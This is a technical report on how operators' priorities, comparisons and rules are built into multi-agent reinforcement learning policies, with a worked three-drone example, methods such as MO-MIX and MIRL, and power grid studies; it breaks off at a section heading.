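# How human operators' preferences are built into multi-agent control policies

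## Operators, teams of agents and the forms a preference can take

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents at once, by trial and error, so that their joint behaviour earns a high reward. Researchers are developing it for teams of drones and boats, for air and rail traffic, and for power grids. In these settings a person, the operator, remains responsible for supervising or directing the agents while they work. Operators have preferences about which goals matter most, which habits are good practice and what must never happen. This report is about how such priorities, judgements and rules are built into the agents' behaviour.

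The evidence comes from two bodies of research that seldom overlap. Researchers have tested most methods for multi-agent teams with judgements from a script or an AI model. Most studies with working operators looked at single pieces of machine advice rather than teams of agents.

### Operators and developers

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe operators in three kinds of control room. Power grid engineers look for lines that are about to overload. They can change how the grid connects, reschedule generation, limit consumption or draw on batteries, and they find the right action through experience and by trying options in a simulator. Rail dispatchers change a train's speed, path or platform, sometimes within minutes of an accident. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split a region of airspace into smaller sectors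 and when to merge them. Their goals conflict, because more aircraft in a sector means more capacity but also more work for the controller and a higher risk of a critical event. Many parties have a say in air traffic decisions, but a single operator typically makes the final one.

The developer who writes the reward has a different job from the operator. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes reward design in practice as a collaboration between a domain expert and a reinforcement learning practitioner. The expert knows the task but typically lacks the training to write a reward function, and so expresses preferences, limits or desired outcomes, which the practitioner has to turn into numbers. The operator on shift may be neither of these people, and may first encounter the policy when it is finished.

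### The three-drone example

In a hypothetical example, one operator supervises three drones, A, B and C, as they inspect 40 pylons around a town. The flight lasts 120 time steps of ten seconds each. At each step, a drone can fly to one of four neighbouring squares on a map or hold its position. It has access to its own position, battery charge and camera images, and it senses other drones only when they are near.

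The operator wants wide coverage, low energy use and little time over houses. In numbers:

- Coverage is the share of the 40 pylons that at least one drone has inspected by the end.
- Energy is the share of the team's combined battery charge that the flight uses.
- Time over houses is the share of the 360 drone-steps (three drones times 120 steps) that the drones spend above houses.

The operator also forbids two drones from being in the same corridor, a narrow strip of airspace, at the same step. This rule is separate from the three goals, and no amount of coverage makes up for breaking it.

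Suppose the team inspects 32 pylons, uses 60% of its charge and spends 36 drone-steps above houses. Its scores are 0.80, −0.60 and −0.10. The last two are negative because less is better.

Turning a wish into a measurable quantity already takes some interpretation. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose asking why each stated objective matters until reaching a fundamental reason, and only then choosing what to measure. An operator who says "stay away from houses" may be worried about noise or about a drone falling on someone. If the worry is noise, altitude matters too, and the measure above leaves it out.

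The example is ahead of ordinary practice. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, notes that current US civil rules for small drones bar one person from flying more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. It also cites field studies from a US military research programme in which one person could supervise 100 robots, though the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a paper on commanding drone teams in plain language, points out that each extra drone adds more waypoints to set and another video stream to watch. The number of robots one person can handle depends on how long each robot can go without attention relative to how long it takes to attend to it. The main attraction of training the team is therefore that it can produce policies that need little attention.

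### Agents, rewards and returns

An agent is a program that chooses actions. At each time step it receives an observation and acts, and during training it also receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of situations and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards sometimes counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

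A reward function therefore also ranks behaviour, even if its author did not think of it that way. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, even though the penalty for a crash looks heavy.

With several agents, the standard description of the problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from nine parts, each with its own symbol. Applied to the drones, the symbols mean the following:

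- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents: A, B and C.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states. A state is the full truth at one moment, including every position, every battery charge and the pylons still to inspect. A distribution $b_0$ gives the chances of each starting state.
- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, five for each drone. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
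- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Wind is one reason why this is not always 0 or 1.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number that the whole team shares.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive.
- $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, once the agents have acted and a new state has come about. In fog a camera may miss a pylon.
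- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps: 120.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. For a flight of fixed length it can simply be 1.

No drone sees the whole state, so it helps a drone to remember. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of its own actions and observations. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse: a drone that saw another enter a corridor a minute ago would have no record of it. The agents' policies together are the joint policy $\pi$, and its value is the expected return from the start of the flight:

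$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Checking every joint policy to find the best one is impractical even for toy problems. By Amato's formula, three drones, each with two actions, two possible observations and four time steps, would have $2^{15}$, or 32,768, deterministic policies each, and about 35 trillion joint policies.

### Centralised training, decentralised execution

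A team can be run by a central controller that sees everything and chooses every action. The number of joint actions then grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three drones with five actions each have 125 joint actions, and ten have almost ten million. The controller also needs a fast and reliable link to every drone. At the other extreme, each agent learns alone. This is simple, but each agent's surroundings keep changing because its teammates are learning too.

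The most common arrangement, centralised training for decentralised execution, lies in between. Developers train the team in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use information that no agent will have during execution, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato observes that the term has never had a formal definition, and applies it to any method that uses information or coordination during training that is unavailable during execution. Xia and Herrmann (2026) use a typical version in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. During training, a central "critic" network estimates expected return from the observations and actions of all agents. They remove the critic before deployment.

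With this arrangement, training can reward a quality that no single drone could measure, such as the whole team's coverage. But an operator who changes priorities mid-flight has to send the change to every drone, and each policy must already be able to respond to it.

### Credit assignment

A shared reward gives all agents a reason to cooperate, but it does not show how much each one contributed. Suppose that, of the 32 pylons inspected in the example flight, A inspected 17, B inspected 14 and C only one. All three drones receive the same coverage score of 0.80. Without C, the team would still have reached 31 pylons, so C added only 1/40, or 0.025, to the score. Working out each agent's contribution is the problem of credit assignment. Training that neglects it can lead to what Xia and Herrmann call the lazy agent problem, where an agent that does little still collects a high reward because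 its teammates do well.

The difficulty grows with the size of the team. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) distinguishes two main remedies. One isolates the contribution of a single agent, as in the calculation for C. A reward that pays each agent this marginal contribution is a difference reward, a method that *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists among the standard ones. The other remedy splits the team's value into parts. Its simplest form, value decomposition networks, assumes that the value of a joint action is roughly a sum with one term per agent:

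$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Each drone can then pick the action with the highest score in its own term. A later method, QMIX, allows more flexible combinations, provided that a higher score for one agent never lowers the team's total. Amato notes that this should fail where the right action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment. The corridor rule is an example, because when A and B reach an entrance together, going in is right for A only if B holds back.

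### What a hand-written reward leaves out

Even perfect credit assignment only helps the team pursue the reward it has. In conventional reinforcement learning, a designer writes that reward. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, attributes much of the difficulty to having to combine several competing goals into one number.

Published reward functions can favor clearly bad outcomes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used nine reward functions from the research literature to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. Seven of the nine ranked the crash higher. The paper also warns that leaving a goal out of the reward amounts to indifference to it, so a reward for progress that ignores passengers can produce violent acceleration. Designers often catch such faults by watching the trained agent and adjusting the numbers,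 but a reward tuned this way may suit only the test conditions. Shi and Knox still describe this trial and error as common among experts in 2026.

Experienced operators' preferences are especially easy to miss because much of what they care about is habit. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems built with power grid operators, includes one such habit. Its hand-written reward has three weighted parts: keeping the grid running, avoiding overloaded or disconnected lines, and limiting cost. Under normal conditions, operators also prefer to keep the grid's starting layout, but learning to restore it is hard for an agent with very many switching options. *RL2Grid* therefore adds this habit as a fixed routine. The agent acts when a line passes 95% of its capacity, and otherwise the routine undoes earlier changes, one substation at a time.

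On a small grid of 14 substations, one common algorithm kept the grid running for 74% of a month by itself and for 97% with the routine based on operators' knowledge. On a grid of 118 substations, the figures were 4% and 28%. Doing nothing while the lines were safe worked slightly better than the routine on the small grid (99%) and worse on the large one (18%). So operators' knowledge helped a great deal, though part of the gain came from leaving a healthy grid alone. The tests used one agent for the whole grid, and they measured how long the grid kept running but not what operators thought of the result.

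### The forms a preference can take

An operator can express a preference in several ways, and they enter at different moments.

| Form | On the three drones | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on goals | Coverage 0.5, energy 0.2, time over houses 0.3 | Before training, or at run time if the policy takes weights as an input |
| Comparisons | "The first flight was better than the second" | Usually during training |
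| Demonstrations | A flight that people steer by hand | Before training |
| Corrections | The same flight, with B sent around the school | During training or at run time |
| Instructions in words | "Finish the north side before the wind rises" | Before training, as reward code, or at run time, as a command |
| Rules | Never two drones in one corridor | Before training, and in force at every step of use |

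Objective weights are numbers that represent how much each goal matters. Xia and Herrmann use weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and the team's value is the weighted sum of its scores. The weights describe the result the operator wants from the team as a whole. They do not specify whether all three drones should save energy or one should do the long flights.

Comparisons take less effort from the operator, who only has to pick the better of two recordings. An algorithm uses many such answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly the person would rate a piece of behaviour. Ratings are usually related to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, in which a larger gap in rating makes the choice more predictable. In experiments, a script or a language model often replaces the person as a stand-in labeller. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for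 Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) survey 141 papers and argue that pairwise comparison is a very limited way for people to give feedback.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as an example of good behaviour for the agent to imitate, and a correction as an improved version of a flawed trajectory. Both carry more detail than a choice between two recordings. However, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same demonstration can fit many different rewards, that agents struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. Demonstrations are also hard to give for a team of agents, since one person can hardly fly three drones at once.

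Operators can use written instructions to define rewards for training or to assign tasks during a mission. In *RDA*, an AI model turns a written task into reward code, and training follows. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, the operator types one sentence during the mission, such as a request to check some houses for fire, and a language model plans the flights by writing code, without changing any reward. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists direct commands, language instructions, preferences and demonstrations among the inputs that researchers already use to steer teams of agents.

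A rule can enter training as a constraint, a limit separate from the reward. Marchesini and colleagues set the limit on total unmet electricity demand at zero. Training with a constraint does not guarantee that the finished policy will obey it, so some systems add a shield, a component that blocks actions that could break the rule.

Operators' priorities change during a shift. Mussi and colleagues describe a highly automated form of train rescheduling in which supervisors review the system's performance and adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. A policy trained for one fixed set of weights would need retraining after each such change, but a preference-conditioned policy would not, because it takes the weights as input and was trained with many different settings.

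## Weights on competing goals

Before a team can respond to an operator's weights, its training has to keep the goals apart. Instead of one reward per time step, the simulator returns a list of rewards, one for each goal. This list is the vector reward. Adding it up over a flight gives the joint policy $\pi$ a vector of expected returns, $(V_1^{\pi}, \ldots, V_d^{\pi})$, with one entry for each of $d$ goals. The operator's weights then turn the vector into a single score:

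$$V_{\mathbf{w}}^{\pi} = w_1 V_1^{\pi} + \cdots + w_d V_d^{\pi}$$

This weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. The example flight scored 0.80 for coverage, −0.60 for energy and −0.10 for time over houses. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, its weighted score is 0.40 − 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.25. The method works only if the goals are scored on comparable scales. If coverage were a count of pylons, from 0 to 40, it would far outweigh the other two goals.

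In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues object that tuning a weighted sum of goals by trial and error leaves engineers guessing at priorities that other people should set. Guessing is also hard, because doubling the weight on a power system's output does not necessarily double the output. A single score also explains little about a decision. If a household robot breaks a vase, the score may show only that swerving would have lowered it by 3.451 points. Separate scores for each goal could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the risk of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and the owner could then say whether that risk was acceptable.

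Two joint policies can be compared without weights if one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes of all policies that no other policy dominates. Along the front, doing better on one goal means doing worse on another, so choosing a point requires a preference.

### Three outcomes and one weight

Suppose training has produced three joint policies for the drones. To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out energy and replaces time over houses with a quiet score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The weight on coverage is $w$, and the weight on quiet is $1 - w$.

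| Joint policy | Coverage | Quiet | Score at $w$ = 0.4 | Score at $w$ = 0.625 | Score at $w$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.675 | 0.78 |
| Quiet | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.675 | 0.64 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.625 | 0.66 |

None of the three policies dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. The wide policy wins when the weight on coverage, $w$, is above 0.625, and the quiet policy wins when $w$ is below 0.625. The middle policy never wins, because it beats the wide policy only when $w$ is below 0.5 and the quiet policy only when $w$ is above 0.75.

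An operator could still have a good reason to want the middle policy, for example if the contract requires covering at least 28 of the 40 pylons on every flight, a coverage of 0.7. The quiet policy falls short, and the middle policy meets the requirement with less noise than the wide one. Yet no setting of the weights selects the middle policy. The weights also give poor control near the tipping point, where moving $w$ from 0.62 to 0.63 switches the team directly from quiet flights to noisy ones.

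The loss matters less to an operator who cares only about averages. Flying the quiet policy twice and the wide policy once gives an average coverage of 0.70 and an average quiet of 0.63, which is better than the middle policy, but two of the three flights miss the contract's minimum. In *MOMAland*, a collection of test problems for teams with several goals, Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) distinguish two criteria for these cases. Scalarised expected returns apply the preference to the average outcome of many runs, while expected scalarised returns apply it to each run and then average the results. The two criteria agree when the weights are linear, but with other preferences, choosing the wrong one can drastically change how the agents behave together.

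### Priority orders and non-linear utilities

An alternative to weights is a strict priority (lexicographic) order, in which the operator ranks the goals and a lower goal counts only when policies tie on every goal above it. With coverage first, the wide policy wins. The order is easy to state and the operator doesn't have to choose numbers, but it is extreme, because a policy with a coverage of 0.901 beats one with 0.900 however much more noise it makes. Estimates from training also rarely tie exactly, so the lower goals may never affect the choice.

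A threshold makes the priority order less strict. If coverage counts only up to 0.7, the wide and middle policies tie on coverage, and the middle policy wins because it is quieter. The choice depends heavily on the operator's threshold. The wide policy wins at 0.71, and the quiet policy wins at 0.60.

Another remedy is a non-linear utility, a formula that scores outcomes by something other than a weighted sum. The Tchebycheff utility multiplies each goal's shortfall from an ideal by that goal's weight and scores the policy by the largest result, where lower is better. With an ideal of 1 for both goals and a weight of 0.625 on coverage, the largest weighted shortfall is about 0.26 for the wide policy, 0.25 for the quiet one and 0.19 for the middle one. The middle policy therefore wins, as it does for any weight on coverage between about 0.56 and 0.70.

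Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, study a smoothed version of this utility. For a single agent, in problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, they prove that each preference leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal outcome and that a small change in the preference can cause only a proportionately small change in the outcome. An operator adjusting the preference would want both properties, but the proof does not cover teams or large problems.

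Non-linear utilities are harder to train for. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, and Hayes and colleagues point out that this doesn't work with a non-linear utility. Under the contract, for example, the 28th pylon is worth far more than the 29th, so the value of an inspection depends on how many the team has already done. A single agent can keep a running count, but a drone that senses only nearby teammates cannot know the team's total unless the others report to it.

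### Training one policy for many weights

Most work on teams has therefore kept the weighted sum and used preference-conditioned policies to make the weights adjustable. A drone's policy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, \mathbf{w})$, chooses an action $a_i$ based on the drone's own history $h_i$ and the current weights $\mathbf{w}$.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MO-MIX*, a method first published in 2023, train such a policy for a team. Their procedure repeats five steps:

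1. The algorithm draws a set of weights. For two goals there are 81 settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.0125.
2. The agents run an episode with these weights. Each agent's network receives its own observation, its previous action and the weights. Two numbers could easily get lost among the other inputs, so the algorithm repeats them until they fill 14 inputs.
3. For every possible action, the network estimates a separate value for each goal. The agent combines the estimates using the weights and takes the action with the highest total, apart from occasional random actions to explore.
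4. A mixing network combines the agents' estimates into estimates for the team, one goal at a time. As in QMIX, a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the team's estimate.
5. The algorithm compares the team's estimates with the rewards that followed and corrects the networks. It also considers other weights for the same stored episodes, so a flight that suited one preference badly can still improve the policy for another.

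Suppose a drone estimates that crossing a street of houses would raise coverage by 0.05 and reduce quiet by 0.04, while holding its position would change neither. With weights of 0.7 on coverage and 0.3 on quiet, crossing is worth 0.035 − 0.012 = 0.023, so the drone crosses. If the weights are swapped, the same estimates make crossing worth 0.015 − 0.028 = −0.013, so the drone stays.

In practice the estimates also depend on the weights, because the weights affect what the team does next. *PCHC* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, calls accurate value estimation under changing weights a key challenge. Reusing old episodes can also cause problems, because some methods relabel an episode with the trade-off the agent achieved instead of the one requested. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a simulated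 hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Relabelling replaces every preference requested during that episode with the same narrow trade-off, so the policy trains on fewer preferences than its designers intended.

A policy that is given weights may not behave in line with them. Hu and colleagues explain that some trade-offs are harder to learn than others. A walking robot can save energy by standing still, but learning to be both fast and energy-efficient takes much more training. Their algorithm therefore records the best trade-offs found so far and draws weights more often from the regions where it has found few. Checking whether the policy's behaviour then follows the weights requires a separate test, which is the subject of *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026).

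### One adjustable policy or a set of policies

The main alternative is to train a separate joint policy for each of many weight settings and let the operator pick one. Felten and colleagues provide a simple version with MOMAland. Their method rescales the rewards, fixes one set of weights, trains a team with a standard algorithm, and keeps the resulting policy if no earlier policy dominates it. It then repeats the process with new weights. In a task where simulated walkers must carry a package together quickly without shaking it, 20 weight settings produced only four policies that were not dominated. In other MOMAland tasks, which are closer to the drone example, drones surround a target while staying as far apart as they can.

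With a set of policies, the operator chooses between outcomes rather than numerical weights, and developers can test every policy before anyone uses it. But the operator is limited to the trade-offs in the set, and changing priorities mid-flight means changing the policy on every drone.

Researchers often compare the two approaches by measuring hypervolume. With two goals, this is the area between the outcomes found and a deliberately poor reference point. With a reference point of (0, 0), the hypervolume of the three drone policies is 0.59, and it would be 0.57 without the middle policy. Another measure, expected utility, averages the best weighted score over many weight settings. The middle policy does not raise expected utility, because no weights select it.

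Hu and colleagues tested MO-MIX on three simulated agents that had to stay close to three landmarks but far from one another. They compared it with 41 separate runs of QMIX, each with its own weights. MO-MIX reached a hypervolume about 17% higher and found 40 undominated trade-offs on average, while the QMIX runs found 17. It needed 75,000 training episodes, compared with 1,025,000 for all the QMIX runs together. Increasing the number of QMIX runs to 101 helped only slightly. MO-MIX also did better in a combat game with attack and escape as the two goals. Hu and colleagues did not test it with three or more goals.

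### How each agent should contribute

Weights for the whole team do not specify which drone should do what, and giving every agent the same weights can cause conflict. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two self-driving cars at a junction without signals. They may collide if both put efficiency first, or both wait if they put safety first. It works better for one to favour passing and the other yielding.

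Xia and Herrmann's method, MIRL, uses a team preference and an individual preference for each agent, all expressed as weights on the same goals. The user sets the team preference, which stays fixed during training, while training adjusts the individual preferences. The individual preferences affect how the agents learn, but only the team preference is used to evaluate the result.

MIRL begins with credit assignment. Its central critic estimates the team's future return separately for each goal. To judge one agent's action, the algorithm asks what the team could have expected if that agent had acted differently while the others did the same:

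$$\mathbf{A}_i = \mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i'}\big[\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o}, (a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}))\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{Q}$ is the critic's list of estimates, $\mathbf{o}$ the observations of all agents and $\mathbf{a}$ their actions. The second term averages the estimates over alternatives $a_i'$ to agent $i$'s action, drawn from that agent's current policy. When actions are continuous, the algorithm samples eight alternatives.

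Suppose drone C flies north over some houses. The critic estimates 0.80 for coverage and 0.60 for quiet, and the averages over C's alternatives are 0.76 and 0.65, so C's credit is +0.04 for coverage and −0.05 for quiet. If C's individual preference weights are 0.7 for coverage and 0.3 for quiet, the weighted credit is +0.013, and training makes the action more likely. For a drone with the two weights reversed, the weighted credit is −0.023, and training makes the same action less likely.

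The individual preferences themselves change by a meta-gradient, a calculation of how a setting of the learning process affects what the agents learn. First, the algorithm updates the policies using the current individual preferences. Then it runs new episodes with the updated policies and judges them by the team preference. Finally, it works out how a slightly different individual preference would have changed the update, and whether that would have served the team better:

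$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{meta}}}{\partial \eta_i} \approx \frac{\partial J_{\text{meta}}}{\partial \theta'} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta_i}$$

In this formula, $J_{\text{meta}}$ measures performance under the team preference, $\theta'$ stands for the parameters of the updated policies, and $\eta_i$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine agent $i$'s preference. The calculation includes only the most recent update, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

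MIRL has two versions. In the static version, each agent ends up with a fixed individual preference. In the dynamic version, a small network produces a new preference at every step from what the agent has observed, so a drone could favour coverage early in a flight and quiet later.

Xia and Herrmann tested both on four tasks with two or three simulated agents. The agents had to cover landmarks (Spread), form a circle (Formation), line up evenly (Line), or tell each other where to go (Reference). The two goals were to do the task well and to use little energy. Each method had the same total training, and the results are averages over three runs. Among the comparison methods, MO-COMA uses the separate credit for each goal but no individual preferences. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, and the table gives its best variant for each task.

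| Hypervolume | MO-MIX | Best PPO variant | MO-COMA | MIRL, static | MIRL, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,213 | 1,512 | 1,570 | 1,581 | 1,595 |
| Formation | 1,526 | 1,975 | 2,179 | 2,187 | 2,196 |
| Line | 1,239 | 1,697 | 1,959 | 1,957 | 1,966 |
| Reference | 2,016 | 2,413 | 2,567 | 2,587 | 2,587 |

Dynamic MIRL has the highest average on every task, but it beats MO-COMA by only 0.4% to 1.6%. With three runs per task, gaps of this size are hard to tell from chance. On Line, for instance, the gap is 7 points, while the standard deviation between runs is about 25. MO-COMA beats the best PPO variant by a larger margin, 4% to 15%. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from separate credit for each goal, although MO-COMA differs from the PPO variants in other ways.

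MO-MIX does much worse here than in its developers' own tests. It had to choose from a short list of movements while the other methods could steer freely, and one network had to learn every trade-off within the same training budget. The two papers therefore do not show whether one adjustable policy is better than a set of separate policies. MIRL produces a separate joint policy for each of 21 team preferences, so an operator who changed priorities would have to switch to another policy.

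The individual preferences diverged during training, as intended. Xia and Herrmann caution that their tasks do not show whether a given preference corresponds to a recognisable role, so an operator could not yet conclude from drone C's learned weights that C is the one saving energy.

Wang and colleagues also let each agent learn its own preference, and they reward the team for keeping the preferences different. They prove that this diversity can speed up the team's improvement, assuming each agent favours the goals where it helps the team most. In a task with two agents and two landmarks, the agents came to prefer different landmarks and succeeded every time, while the best comparison method succeeded 80% of the time. Too strong a push for diversity slowed learning. In these tests the team optimized a single number, such as task success, so the method shows how to divide work between agents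 but not how to follow an operator's trade-off.

### When agents or stakeholders want different things

In the work described so far, one operator sets one preference for the whole team. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) introduced a wider classification, which Felten and colleagues adopt. Agents may share a reward or each have their own, and the utility may belong to the team, to each individual, or to a society that has to combine its members' wishes.

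When each agent has its own reward, putting less weight on a goal can help the group achieve it. In one MOMAland problem, 4,200 simulated drivers choose between three routes based on travel time and tolls. When every driver considers only time, they all crowd onto the same route, and the average trip takes 18 units of time. When they give tolls at least half the weight, they spread out and the average falls to 15, the best possible for the group. The tolls reflect the delay each driver causes others, so giving them weight makes selfish drivers act more cooperatively.

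Agents with different utilities are harder to handle. The usual aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Felten and colleagues note that an equilibrium may not exist when there are several goals and utilities are non-linear. Agents may also gain by hiding their preferences, which makes it harder to learn what their users want. Li, Luo and colleagues propose a method for agents with different utilities in *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity*, but research on such cases is still at an early stage.

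Even when one operator controls all three drones, the people around them have different interests. Suppose the power company puts a weight of 0.8 on coverage and the town council puts 0.2. The average, 0.5, selects the quiet policy, the same policy the council would have chosen alone. Averaging the weights does not average the outcomes, so people who have to compromise may do better to discuss the outcomes directly.

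### Sets of trade-offs for power grid operators

Power grids are a natural place to offer such a choice because operators already weigh safety margins against disruption. Two studies from 2025 trained a single agent for the whole grid and produced a range of trade-offs.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) uses three goals, which are keeping power lines well below their limits, staying close to the grid's normal layout, and switching rarely. Its method chooses weights step by step, starting with policies trained on only one goal each. It then finds the weights at which the best policy so far changes, like 0.625 in the drone example, and trains next where a new policy could bring the largest improvement. This covered the trade-offs about twice as densely as choosing weights at random. Because the method relies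 on weighted sums, it cannot search for outcomes like the middle drone policy.

The study then tested how long the policies could keep the grid running when lines failed at random. With no failures, the multi-objective policies lasted for 95% of the test period on average, against 83% for policies trained on line loading alone. With up to two failures a day, the figures were 98% and 59%, and with up to four, 90% and 66%. The comparison gives the multi-objective approach an advantage, because an automatic rule picked the longest-lasting policy from each set, while the single-goal method produced only one policy. The test data also covered only two weeks, and the grid had only five substations. Lautenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that this grid does not reflect the complexity of a real one.

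In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) worked at a realistic scale, with historical data from the European grid operator TenneT and a network of 1,659 substations. Their use case comes from GridOptions, a tool for planning grid layouts a day ahead. The two goals were to limit the highest load any line would carry if one component failed, and to change the layout as few times as possible during the day.

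Training for many different weights would have taken too long on a grid of this size, so an agent was trained with one fixed set of weights. A planning program then used the agent's suggestions to build the range of options. For each possible number of layout changes, it searched for the plan with the lowest peak load, and at the end it discarded the dominated plans. This took four to seven minutes for each day. An operator would see how much safety margin one more change would add and would never have to state a weight.

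At least one plan kept the load within limits on all 31 test days from the same period as the training data. On 181 later days, the success rate fell but stayed above 75%, which was still better than a set of fixed layouts designed by experts. Neither study reports a trial in which operators chose from the options, so it is unknown whether operators would find the options useful or which trade-offs they would pick.

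## Learning a reward from comparisons of whole-team behaviour

Weights work only for goals that developers have already chosen and can measure. But an operator may dislike a flight for a reason the developers did not list, such as the drones repeatedly swapping sides of the town. Preference-based reinforcement learning infers a reward from the operator's comparisons of recordings, without needing a list of goals.

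### From choices to a reward

For the drones, the basic procedure has four steps:

1. The developers record many flights of the whole team.
2. The operator watches two recordings at a time and picks the better one.
3. An algorithm fits a reward model to these choices. For each time step, the model takes in the situation and the drones' actions and returns a number, the predicted reward.
4. A multi-agent learning algorithm trains the joint policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.

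The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $\hat{R}(\tau)$ be the predicted return of recording $\tau$. The probability that the operator prefers recording $\tau_1$ to recording $\tau_2$ is then

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\tau_2)}}$$

If the predicted returns are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Equal returns give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

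Fitting the reward model means making the operator's actual choices as probable as possible. The algorithm does this by minimising a loss, summed over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, where $\tau^+$ is the recording that the operator chose and $\tau^-$ the other one:

$$L = -\sum_{(\tau^+, \tau^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \ln P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-)$$

In the example, the loss increases by −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the operator chooses the first recording, and by 1.31 if the operator chooses the second. In the second case, training moves the two predicted returns closer together or reverses their order. An occasional inconsistent answer does little harm because the model assigns some probability to the less likely choice, and more when two flights are about equally good.

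The algorithm can learn from a fixed set of recordings, which makes the method "offline", or keep recording new flights as the policy improves. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps recording, and gets its labels by comparing episode rewards or from a language model. Most of the team methods below are offline, which avoids flights by half-trained policies but means the team cannot test an action to check whether the predicted reward was right.

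### One label for three drones

The operator's choice concerns the flight as a whole, so a single label has to cover all 360 drone-steps.

Suppose the team return of a flight is 2. One reward model might give drones A, B and C rewards of (1, 1, 0), and another might give them (0, 1, 1). Both sets add up to 2, so the models make the same prediction when the operator compares this flight with another, and the operator's label fits them equally well. The credit assignment problem therefore now arises in learning the reward model, because training with the first model encourages what A did, while training with the second encourages what C did.

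More varied recordings can help. If C stays on the ground in another flight while A and B do exactly what they did before, and the operator likes that flight just as much, C probably contributed little. Developers can also use one reward model for all three drones, so that what it learns from A's inspections also applies to C's.

Comparing whole-team behaviour can also hide one agent's good work when the team does poorly. In *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two recordings of three agents. The first is better overall, but the third agent does better in the second, so a method that copies the preferred recording would copy the third agent's worse behaviour. They expect such mixed results when people of different skill steer the recorded robots. Their method and *DPM* therefore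 add labels for individual agents, which the next section covers.

### Which recordings the dataset must contain

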